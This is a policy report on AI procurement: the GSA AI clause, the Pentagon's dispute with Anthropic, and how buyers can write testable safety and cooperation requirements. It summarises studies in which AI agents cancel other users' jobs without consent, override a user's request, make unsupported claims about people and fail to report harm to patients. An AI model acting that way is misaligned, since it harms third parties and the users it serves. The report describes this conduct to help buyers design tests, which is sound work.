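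The accuracy provision comes closest to requiring a behavioural disposition, and unlike most of the others, it applies to training. But a vendor's other customers also want accurate answers, so k in the threshold formula is probably negative, and most vendors would make reasonable efforts without the provision. It may help the government act against an unusually careless vendor, but it is unlikely to distinguish among the leading ones.

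No provision in the clause covers whether an agency's AI agent keeps its agreements with another agent or tries to deceive it. A summary of the agent's actions might reveal that it had broken an agreement, but the vendor would have no duty to prevent the breach.

The right to test models and suspend their use could matter more than all the duties stated in the clause. GSA could choose a safety benchmark, test every model in its contracts and stop using those that scored poorly. That would create a demanding purchasing standard without changing the clause. Vendors can't prepare for such a standard until GSA tells them roughly what it will test and what result it expects.

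#### Limits on spillover

Some data rules make it harder for the government's purchases to improve AI for anyone else. The March draft reserved custom developments, including customized models, for the government's exclusive use and barred vendors from benefiting from them in any other way without written permission. The final clause requires contractors to delete custom developments when the contract closes, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Zava notes that custom developments explicitly include the weights of fine-tuned models.

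If an agency paid a vendor to fine-tune a model to stop inventing legal citations, the vendor would have to delete the improved weights at the end of the contract and could not copy them into its main product. The vendor could still make a similar improvement independently.

These rules protect confidential information that a fine-tuned model might reveal. A buyer that also wanted to improve the wider market could let the vendor keep any safety work that contains no government data, such as a general method for training models to admit uncertainty.

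### How vendors influenced the standard

Vendors can change a purchasing standard before it takes effect, as the GSA clause shows. The calculations earlier in this report leave out that option and assume that vendors either accept or refuse the standard a buyer announces.

Some of the final changes closely match what vendors requested. Nvidia wrote in its comments that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA now requires contractors to pass the terms down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Palantir and the Coalition said that contractors couldn't answer for models they didn't control. GSA replaced the duty to "ensure" neutrality with a duty to make reasonable efforts at accuracy, and contractors now need only use "best efforts" when vetting subcontractors.

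People outside industry also had influence. The civil society groups opposed the neutrality language too, and GSA's definition of the usage information that vendors must protect resembles a test that procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman had proposed at a public listening session. When several groups want the same change, it is hard to tell whose argument or influence produced it.

Vendors also lost on some points. GSA did not withdraw the clause, and it gave open-weight models no exception from the foreign-control flowdown. The June draft exempted LLMs inside common products such as word processors, but the final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. GSA tightened the neutrality requirement after the first round of comments, then relaxed it after the second.

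Vendors had some bargaining power because GSA needed them in its contracts. Members of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement account for a significant share of sales through those contracts, according to its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Companies also warned that the clause might lead them to seek government work outside GSA. A vendor that can sell to the same agencies through other contracts doesn't lose all its federal business by refusing GSA's terms, so GSA's effective share of its profit is smaller than the federal government's.

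Vendor influence did not always make the standard worse for safety. Removing the ban on refusals let vendors keep their own limits on use, and a flowdown duty that a publisher can't fulfil doesn't make its model any safer. But tying flowdown to data suits data protection, since whoever holds the data can protect it, better than it suits model behaviour, over which the developer has the most control. An open model's publisher now falls outside the flowdown if it never handles government data, and the contractor using the model can adjust it but can't redo its original training.

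The duty to report weaker guardrails stayed almost unchanged through both revisions. Industry objected mainly to other terms, probably because giving notice takes a vendor very little effort. Vendors might have resisted much more if the contracts had required a minimum score on a safety test.

### Remaining objections

In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will 2026), Tillipman welcomed the removal of most of the neutrality language. She said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. GSA couldn't drop it completely because the executive order is still in force. Vendors must still provide documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists the principles.

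Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at CDT, thinks officials could also use the accuracy provision to "force the hand of a vendor". He still considers the final clause a significant improvement that leaves less room for political abuse.

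Their concern also matters in practice to anyone who wants the clause to reward honesty. If vendors believe that officials judge truthfulness by political criteria, they may adjust a model's answers to please the current administration, and the clause would then reward models for telling officials what they want to hear.

Ross Nodurft, who leads the technology industry group Alliance for Digital Innovation, said the final clause had many improvements but could still hamper companies that want to sell to the government.

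### Extending the clause to other contracts and agencies

GSA scheduled Refresh 34, the Schedule update that adds the clause, for 6 November 2026. If GSA kept to that date and gave contractors the 60 days that Bradley described for an earlier planned update, contractors would have until early January 2027 to accept. Their response will be a better test of the clause than their comments, because they could lose a contract by refusing it.

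The clause still applies only to GSA contracts, and OMB's memoranda leave each agency to write its own terms. A single clause for all agencies would normally go into the FAR, which the FAR Council maintains. The council consists of OMB's procurement office, the Defense Department, GSA and NASA.

The council is already rewriting the FAR. It proposed four rules in June 2026, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026). One revises Part 39, which covers information technology, as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Friday Flash* (2026) reports. An AI clause would fit naturally in Part 39, but the rewrite is meant to simplify the FAR and remove rules that no statute requires, which makes a long new clause harder to justify.

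Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) covers a separate October proposal for rules on how agencies use AI to evaluate bids. These rules would govern the agencies' conduct and wouldn't set requirements for the AI they buy.

Vendors also have to consider how long the current requirements will last. OMB's December memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, and GSA can rescind its deviation. If a vendor spends $60 million changing its main product, the cost averages $12 million a year if the requirement lasts five years, but $60 million if it lasts only one. A temporary requirement therefore raises the threshold share and makes a cheap separate version more attractive.

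## When the buyer penalises a vendor's own safety limits

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Defense Department contract for AI services allow "any lawful use" of the product, which meant a vendor could fail the department's purchasing standard because of its own safety limits. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and the government tried to cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors.

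### How the dispute escalated

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The defence department accepted those limits at first and gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

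In autumn 2025, the department and Anthropic began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's platform for using AI in unclassified work. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the department switch to another vendor if it wanted to.

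Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two different laws. The government's four measures differed greatly in reach:

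| Measure | Whom it affected | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | The department, and contractors in their work for it | Upheld it on 25 September |
| Designation under an older law on military systems, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Suppliers of national security systems | Blocked it on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August |
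| The President's directive | Every federal agency | Blocked it on 26 March and again in August |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any business between a military contractor and Anthropic | Blocked it on 26 March and again in August |

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review exclusions under the 2018 law. Judge Rita Lin heard the case against the other three measures in San Francisco. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the remaining designation while it considered the case (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026), and in September it upheld it by two votes to one.

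On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would grant the request. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

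### Who decides how the military uses a model

The government argues that it should decide which lawful uses the military needs, and that a vendor with a say in those decisions is a security risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the department's risk assessment. He warned that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails or weights, and cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

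The D.C. Circuit majority, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), accepted the government's main argument. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions "trapped in amber". They did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. Thayer (2026), writing for a conservative think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that the military can't plan reliably if a vendor it depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

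Anthropic argues that both uses are unsafe with current models. A mistake by an autonomous weapon could kill soldiers or civilians, and surveillance law was not written for systems that can analyse enormous amounts of data about Americans. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argues that the limits were only contract terms. Once the department had deployed a model on its classified systems, the company could neither see how the department used it nor switch it off. The brief adds that a real saboteur would have signed the contract quietly. Anthropic doesn't dispute that the department may choose another vendor, but says the department punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

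Lin agreed that the punishment was retaliation for protected speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. The rulings differ partly because the courts were applying different laws. The older law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law also covers attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition.

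The government's concern about new versions is reasonable, but it applies to every AI vendor. The government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government also acted inconsistently. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security, and the department planned to keep using it for up to six months after calling it a risk. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

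### Lost sales to the government

According to Anthropic, Hegseth cancelled a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Lin found that eight agencies outside the Defense Department, including the Treasury, the State Department and GSA, had ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products, most of them within hours of the President's directive. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, took interim steps.

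Soon after the designation, Anthropic cut its forecast of 2026 public-sector revenue from more than $500 million to about $350 million, according to AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*. It still expected roughly 70% of the revenue it had originally forecast.

Much of the civilian business came back after Lin blocked the directive. By April, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun using Mythos, a new model Anthropic was offering for cybersecurity work. GSA later negotiated a new discount agreement with the company.

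The Defense Department continued its own move away from Claude. On 10 September, slightly after the 180 days it had allowed in March, Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Michael said the change had "been great" and that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT, but he had led the government's side of the dispute. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official attributed the difference mostly to features that GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

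### Pressure through contractors

Hegseth's order to contractors threatened far more of Anthropic's revenue than the loss of direct sales. A buyer that can make its suppliers join a boycott effectively adds their purchases to its own, so more of the vendor's profit depends on it. In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) gave the example of a company that used Claude for its customer service chatbot. Under Hegseth's order, that company could not have been a defence contractor, even if the chatbot had nothing to do with its military work.

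Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", The Standard reports. A loss of $3 billion, for example, would be about six times the public-sector revenue Anthropic had expected for that year.

The individual deals Anthropic's executives described were much smaller. AllMind lists a paused $15 million deal, a customer that cut a $10 million deal in half, and two financial firms that wouldn't complete deals worth a combined $80 million without the right to cancel them unilaterally. If the paused and uncompleted deals had all fallen through, Anthropic would have lost $100 million in total, including the $5 million cut.

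Anthropic's lawyer said that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts, but Lin says only that they made inquiries and expressed fear and doubt, which is weaker evidence of lost sales.

The government later said it had meant much less than Hegseth's order stated. Justice Department lawyers told Lin's court that defence contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the wider boycott. But several law firms had already suggested that contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic, and one of Anthropic's partners had replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

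A large buyer can therefore shift sales with a threat it has no legal power to carry out. A contractor may lose only some time and money by switching models, but it risks its government business if it ignores the threat. The designation still in force has a narrower effect, keeping Claude out of contractors' work for the department but not out of their other business.

### Growth after the designation

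Early reports predicted that the government's actions would seriously damage Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*, thought the designation would probably slow the company's growth. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* quoted a warning that a ban on dealing with the department's contractors would be "a death blow".

Instead, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the start of the year to more than $30 billion after the company sued, according to Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*. By the end of October, it was $81 billion. When Rao made his estimate, Anthropic's sales to date totaled a little over $5 billion, so a $3 billion loss would have equaled more than half of them. At its third-quarter rate of sales, the company took in $3 billion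 in a little over two weeks.

This growth doesn't show that the designation was harmless. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that it had lost billions of dollars in business. Anthropic had an interest in emphasizing its losses while it was suing, but a company can lose $3 billion in sales and still grow ninefold if demand is strong enough.

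OpenAI offers a rough comparison because it took on Pentagon work and sells to many of the same customers. Over the same ten months, its annualized revenue grew from about $21 billion to between $50 billion and $70 billion, depending on the accounting method. Anthropic therefore grew faster than the rival that gained from its exclusion. But the difference could easily come from their products, and Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute.

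Publicity makes the effect even harder to isolate. The dispute made Anthropic famous for refusing the Pentagon and brought Claude new users. Some may have become paying customers, which would partly offset the contracts Anthropic lost. A lesser-known vendor, or one in a less newsworthy dispute, would not get the same help.

The President's directive and the contractor boycott were also in effect for only about a month before Lin blocked them. Lin noted that her injunction had limited the immediate harm, so Anthropic's growth after March isn't evidence of what a permanent boycott would have done. The case is better evidence about the effects of the narrower designation, which has stayed in force since March.

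### What vendors gave the Pentagon

The Defense Department's business went to vendors that would sell on its terms. The department now uses OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Hegseth's January instruction covered every AI contract, so both companies presumably accepted some version of "any lawful use". He had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

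OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. He was criticizing a competitor on the day it won the work, but a technical safeguard does differ from a contractual limit. A safeguard can make a model refuse a request, while a contractual limit gives the vendor grounds to object if the buyer breaks it. A buyer that wanted either would have to compare the terms, because two vendors that both say they oppose mass surveillance can offer very different protection against it.

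Sales therefore moved to vendors that accepted the buyer's terms. Vendors also adapted somewhat. The department got Anthropic to drop most of its restrictions before the designation, when it was threatening only to withhold a contract. But these concessions covered only military use, and Anthropic's commercial usage policy remained stricter, so the department in effect got a separate version of the product, at least in its terms.

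The threats and penalties that followed did not win the last two concessions from Anthropic, which was still fighting the designation in October. They may have had more effect on other companies. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent from the September ruling that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

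It is hard to measure how much this fear changes vendors' behaviour, because when a company decides not to propose a safety limit, there is no public refusal or cancelled contract to serve as evidence.

### Why Anthropic could refuse

The threshold formula suggests that Anthropic should have accepted, because even a tiny customer is worth keeping when compliance costs almost nothing. Anthropic only had to change two terms in a military contract, and it already offered the military a separate set of models and terms.

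The formula fails here if accepting the terms for one customer affects how others see the company. Anthropic said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. Customers or employees who chose it partly for its stance on safety might have left, even though the product they used stayed the same. If $500 million in public-sector sales had been the only thing at stake, refusing would have paid in February if accepting would have cost Anthropic more than about 6% of its other business. At October's revenue, the figure is only 0.6%. (Both calculations treat revenue as a stand-in for profit.)

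But Anthropic had reason to expect a much larger loss when it refused, because Hegseth had threatened on 24 February to stop the department's partners from working with it. By the company's own estimate of the damage, refusing looked like a bad commercial decision. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic cared about the limits for their own sake, as it said, and could afford to act on that because most of its customers were private. A vendor that made 60% of its sales to the department might have cared just as much and still had to sign or close.

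A buyer that wants safer AI would face the same resistance. If a future administration required a safety test that a leading developer didn't want to take, the developer could give up federal sales worth around 1% of its revenue and carry on. To put more of that revenue at risk, the government would need more than its own purchases. Hegseth used contractors to do this, but Lin ruled that using them this way was illegal. A boycott to promote safety would need a legal basis too.

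If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, it leaves the department a lesser power that a future secretary could use to press vendors for either weaker or stronger safety measures. The majority found it enough that the department considered the "any lawful use" term essential and could connect Anthropic's refusal to a risk covered by the 2018 law. It did not ask whether the term was wise. A secretary who considered independent testing essential might try the same argument against a vendor that refused it, for example by arguing that an untested model could fail during an operation. The next secretary could then drop that requirement and penalise vendors for refusing something else.

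## Writing a safety or cooperation requirement that can be checked

A buyer that wants safe or cooperative AI has to describe the behavior it wants precisely enough for someone else to test. A requirement such as "The system shall be safe" is too vague for the vendor to build to or the buyer to enforce.

*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that buyers start with a principle, turn it into behavior that people can observe in the system, and then write the contract clause. If the principle is human control, the clause might require a case-handling system to let staff override every AI recommendation and to log both the recommendation and the final decision. Before accepting the system, the buyer asks some of its own staff to work through realistic cases and try the override.

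Abbasi and colleagues have proposed this method but have not yet tried it on a real purchase. It suits features like an override button, which a product either has or lacks. Honesty and cooperation are harder to write requirements for because almost every model sometimes fails at them. A clause about them needs a maximum failure rate and a set of situations in which to measure it.

### Documents, processes and behaviour

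A buyer can ask a vendor to supply documents, follow a management process, or show that its product behaves in a certain way.

| Requirement | Cost | Ease of faking | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Low, mostly staff time | Easy, since a vague answer is hard to disprove | Vendors that write well or already keep good records |
| Management process | Moderate, with permanent staff and often an outside assessor | Harder, but a firm can run a process that changes little | Well-organized firms, often larger ones |
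| Behaviour in tests | High for whoever builds and runs the tests | Hard if the tests are secret and realistic | Products that behave as required, at least in tests |

Most requirements in US federal contracts and Microsoft's supplier programme belong to the first two rows. They are still useful to a buyer that tests behaviour, because a test result means little without a document that identifies the version tested, and the buyer won't know when to retest unless the vendor has a process for reporting updates. But the GovAI Coalition's experience shows that documents are a poor substitute for tests.

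### What vendors wrote on their FactSheets

Kuehnert and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 39 completed copies of the coalition's 23-question FactSheet and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers rated each form's level of disclosure on a three-point scale and settled disagreements by discussion.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on this. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned some kind of measure. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so a city could not compare one product's score with another's.

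The interviews help explain these gaps. Agencies often wanted the forms for due diligence, but many vendors treated them as marketing. One vendor said it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form, while another was unwilling to describe its methods because competitors could read the answer. Vendors that had built their products on another company's model often didn't know the answers to questions about training data.

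A form that accepts answers without numbers can put candid vendors at a disadvantage. A vendor that reports 88% accuracy may look worse than one that writes "high accuracy", even if its product is better. A buyer could reduce this problem by naming the dataset and the measure, and by giving the lowest score to any answer without a number.

Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation and combining it with independent audits, trials or tests. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone. The vendors they interviewed all had 200 employees or fewer, so the interviews may not reflect how the largest developers approach such forms.

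### Pass marks and points

Once a buyer can measure behaviour, it can set a pass mark or award points. A pass mark gives vendors no reason to exceed it, a concern Simcoe and Toffel also raised about green standards.

Suppose a vendor's AI agent breaks a rule in 8% of test runs, and a contract would earn the vendor $10 million in profit. Cutting the failure rate to 7% would cost $60,000, and each further percentage point would cost $30,000 more than the last. If the buyer requires a failure rate of 5% or lower, the vendor spends $270,000 to reach 5% and stops.

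Now suppose the buyer sets no pass mark but awards two points for each percentage point by which the failure rate falls below 8%, and each point raises the vendor's chance of winning by one percentage point. Cutting the failure rate by one percentage point is then worth $200,000 to the vendor, so the vendor keeps cutting until the rate reaches 3%, where the next cut would cost $210,000.

A points system doesn't always produce a better result than a pass mark. If every cut cost twice as much, the vendor would stop at 6% under the points system, but it would still pay to reach a 5% pass mark because the whole contract would depend on it.

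A buyer can set a pass mark for the worst behaviour it will accept and award points for doing better. It should award the points in broad bands, because small differences in test results may be due to chance. If an agent fails 4% of 300 test runs, its true failure rate could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 6%.

### What cooperation means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks using tools such as email, a calendar or a code editor. It often works alongside other agents, some of which may serve other people. Cooperation can then mean three things that a buyer can observe:

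- the agent reports a problem to someone who can fix it, even if the problem is outside its own task
- it keeps the agreements it makes with other agents, or gives notice before departing from them
- it doesn't take more than its share of a common resource, and doesn't deceive other agents or undo their work to benefit its own user.

Cooperation needs a separate requirement because an agent can be honest with its user, refuse harmful requests and still cancel a stranger's job to finish its own sooner. The requirement should specify whom the agent must cooperate with. If two suppliers' agents cooperated on the prices they offered a buyer, for example, they would be fixing prices.

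#### Problems that nobody reports

Teams of agents can overlook problems that a single agent would have dealt with. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders.

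With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught far fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, a difference of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but about five with the much older Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17.

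A buyer therefore can't assume that a newer model generation will work better in a team, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on another. A good result for a single agent is even weaker evidence of how a team will behave.

To find out what went wrong, Srinivasan and colleagues also had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents, because agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned tasks. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety, but only four points higher after accounting for these three behaviours. The behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

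A buyer could count the same three behaviours in its own tests, or require a vendor to organize its teams of agents differently. The most reliable fix was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and give every agent a written safety specification. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

The study covers only Claude models, and it treats the single agent's choice as the right one. A hospital with very little money might prefer the teams' programs, which were cheaper to run.

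#### Agents that serve different people

The agents in that study all had the same goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each agent a different user and made the agents share something limited: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or a queue for merging code. In all four settings, the teams got worse results for the group than a single agent that served everyone.

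In the computing test, some agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent. Teams of GPT or Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Claude Sonnet 5 teams averaged 0.59, and Claude Opus 5 teams never did it. But runs with this interference usually produced more valuable work in total. A buyer that scored only the group's output would reward agents for exploiting each other, so it also has to count the interference.

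Opus 5 did much worse in the group-order test. One user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and other agents on the Opus 5 teams overrode it at least once in 72% of runs, about the same rate as for the other three models tested. Opus 5 agents also made unsupported claims about people in 58% of runs. A vendor could truthfully advertise its better result on the earlier test and leave out this one, so the buyer should choose the test that most resembles its own use.

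Some of these failures came from the agents' platform. Other agents usually sent the request to the agent placing the order, but it often hadn't arrived by checkout. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of reruns, compared with about 46% without it. A buyer should therefore test agents on the platform it will use, or a vendor can blame the platform for a poor result.

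*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives another reason to test agents together. In groups of nine, each agent chose one of two services or waited. A group completed all eight jobs if at least six agents chose the first service and at least two chose the second. With two of the models, the groups' results depended heavily on whether all nine agents received the same random number or different ones. The rate at which agents chose each service was nearly the same in both cases, so testing agents one at a time would have shown almost no difference.

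Neither *Aligning AI Teams* nor *Worse Together* directly tests whether agents keep explicit agreements. A buyer could test this by having two agents agree to split a budget, then giving one an urgent reason to overspend.

Buyers should also be careful about who does the scoring. When vendors compete for a contract, none of their models should judge the others. Researchers at Anthropic, or funded by its fellowship programme, wrote both studies, and Claude models judged some of the behaviour. Paliskara and colleagues did not check those judgments against human ones.

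### A sample clause

The clause below is for a buyer whose agents share a budget, calendar or work queue. The numbers are examples.

> **1. Conduct.** The Vendor's agent must (a) report any serious problem it finds to the Buyer's named safety contact; (b) keep its recorded agreements with other agents, or give notice before departing from them; and (c) not cancel, reduce or change another user's work without that user's consent or the Buyer's authority. **2. Test.** Before deployment, a tester whom the Buyer chooses will run the agent 300 times for each duty, using at least 100 different scenarios. The agent will work with at least three other agents, including one from another developer. The Vendor must supply the same model, instructions, tools and safeguards that the Buyer's staff will use. The tester will keep the scenarios secret. **3. Pass mark.** The agent passes if it breaches each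 duty in no more than 6 of the 300 runs. The Buyer may apply the same 2% limit to a random sample of at least 300 occasions in real use. **4. Updates.** The Vendor must give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, instructions, tools or safeguards that could affect these duties. The tester will repeat the test before the Buyer's staff use the new version, and the Vendor must keep the old version available until the new one passes. The Vendor may install an urgent security fix at once, and the test will follow within 14 days. **5. Remedy.** If the agent fails, the Buyer may cut off its access to shared resources and stop paying for it. The Vendor has 30 days to correct the failure and may then take one more test, with new scenarios. If the agent fails again, the Buyer may end the contract without charge and recover the cost of both tests.

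For duty (a), the tester would plant a fault in each scenario and check whether the agent reported it. For the other two duties, the tester could mostly rely on the record of what the agents agreed to and what they did.

The number of runs matters because a bad agent can pass a short test by luck. With 300 independent runs, the chance of passing on one duty is:

| True breach rate | Chance of passing |
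|---|---|
| 1% | 97% |
| 2% | 61% |
| 4% | 4% |

A vendor whose agent breaches a duty exactly 2% of the time would fail more than a third of the tests, so it has some reason to do better than the pass mark. The clause allows only one retest because unlimited attempts would make it easier to pass by luck. With ten attempts, an agent with a 4% breach rate would have about a 35% chance of passing on that duty at least once. The clause also calls for many different scenarios, since repeating the same few 300 times would provide much less information.

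A large buyer can afford the test. Opus 5 teams used an average of 46 million tokens per scenario on Paliskara and colleagues' benchmark. At that rate, 900 runs would use about 41 billion tokens and cost about $41,000, assuming an average price of $1 per million tokens. Writing 300 good scenarios would probably cost more than that. A small city that spends $50,000 a year on AI would have to share the test with other buyers.

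A 2% limit may be too strict for some uses. It looks achievable in the computing test, where Opus 5 never interfered with other users' jobs, but none of the models tested came close to it in the group-order test. A buyer should try the test on several products before setting the pass mark, to make sure at least one can pass.

The duty to keep the old version available is the part of the clause most likely to cause trouble. Running old models is expensive, and a developer may already have announced that it will retire one. Without this duty, though, the buyer might have to choose between an untested model and no model. The GSA AI clause already gives federal agencies testing rights, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

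### Who should do the checking

Vendors know their products best, but they also gain the most from a good result. Buyers have a better incentive to check carefully, though many lack the skill or the time.

Bashir and colleagues model the buyer's side of this problem, and we can use their payoffs to estimate how many users have to check. Suppose a developer earns 4 from each user in each of ten rounds, and safety costs 1 per user per round. An unsafe developer keeps the full 4 from users who never check, but loses the others after the first round. Skipping safety is then no longer more profitable once about 28% of users check. If unsafe developers also pay a penalty of 0.5 per round for each user they still have, the share falls to 16%.

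Checking costs money, so users are tempted to stop once developers behave well, and developers can then cut corners again. One strategy in the model avoids much of this cost. The user checks every time until the developer has been safe for several rounds in a row, then checks only at random, and goes back to checking every time after any failure. A buyer could run the full test before deployment and after major updates, and do random spot checks in between.

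#### Paying auditors to be vigilant

Private auditors can supply the skill that buyers lack, but the way they are paid affects how hard they look. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows why paying them for every unsafe system they catch can fail. In its model, governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods, and companies see its choice before they decide how safe to be.

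Suppose good methods for catching unsafe companies cost a regulator 1, and the government pays it a bounty of 2 for each one it catches. If the regulator invests in these methods, companies behave safely because they expect to be caught otherwise, so the regulator collects no bounties and loses 1. If it doesn't invest, companies cut corners unnoticed and it breaks even. The regulator therefore does better by not investing.

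Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have detected. With a fee of 2, a regulator that invests now earns 1, because companies behave safely and it still gets paid. One that doesn't invest misses the unsafe behaviour and gets nothing.

A buyer could use the same rule for its testers, paying the full fee whether a product passes or fails and reclaiming it if the tester missed a serious problem. Someone then has to find the missed problems. Bova and colleagues say governments would need to keep their own strong monitoring capacity. A buyer could have a second tester repeat a random sample of tests.

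The scheme also works only if good methods are effective enough to deter companies. Bova and colleagues warn against making the fees too generous, since regulators may then slow down development that poses little risk. The argument comes from a mathematical model, but real auditors also care about reputation and legal liability.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

The largest American AI developers will soon have outside auditors anyway. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord*).

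The companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire the auditors, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies' minimum internal standards aren't due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work before the company has settled its own standards.

The Accord is voluntary, and neither its four commitments nor the new deadlines make these audits a condition of federal contracts. OMB's and GSA's current terms don't require them either. A company that missed the deadline might displease the White House, but it would not breach its contracts.

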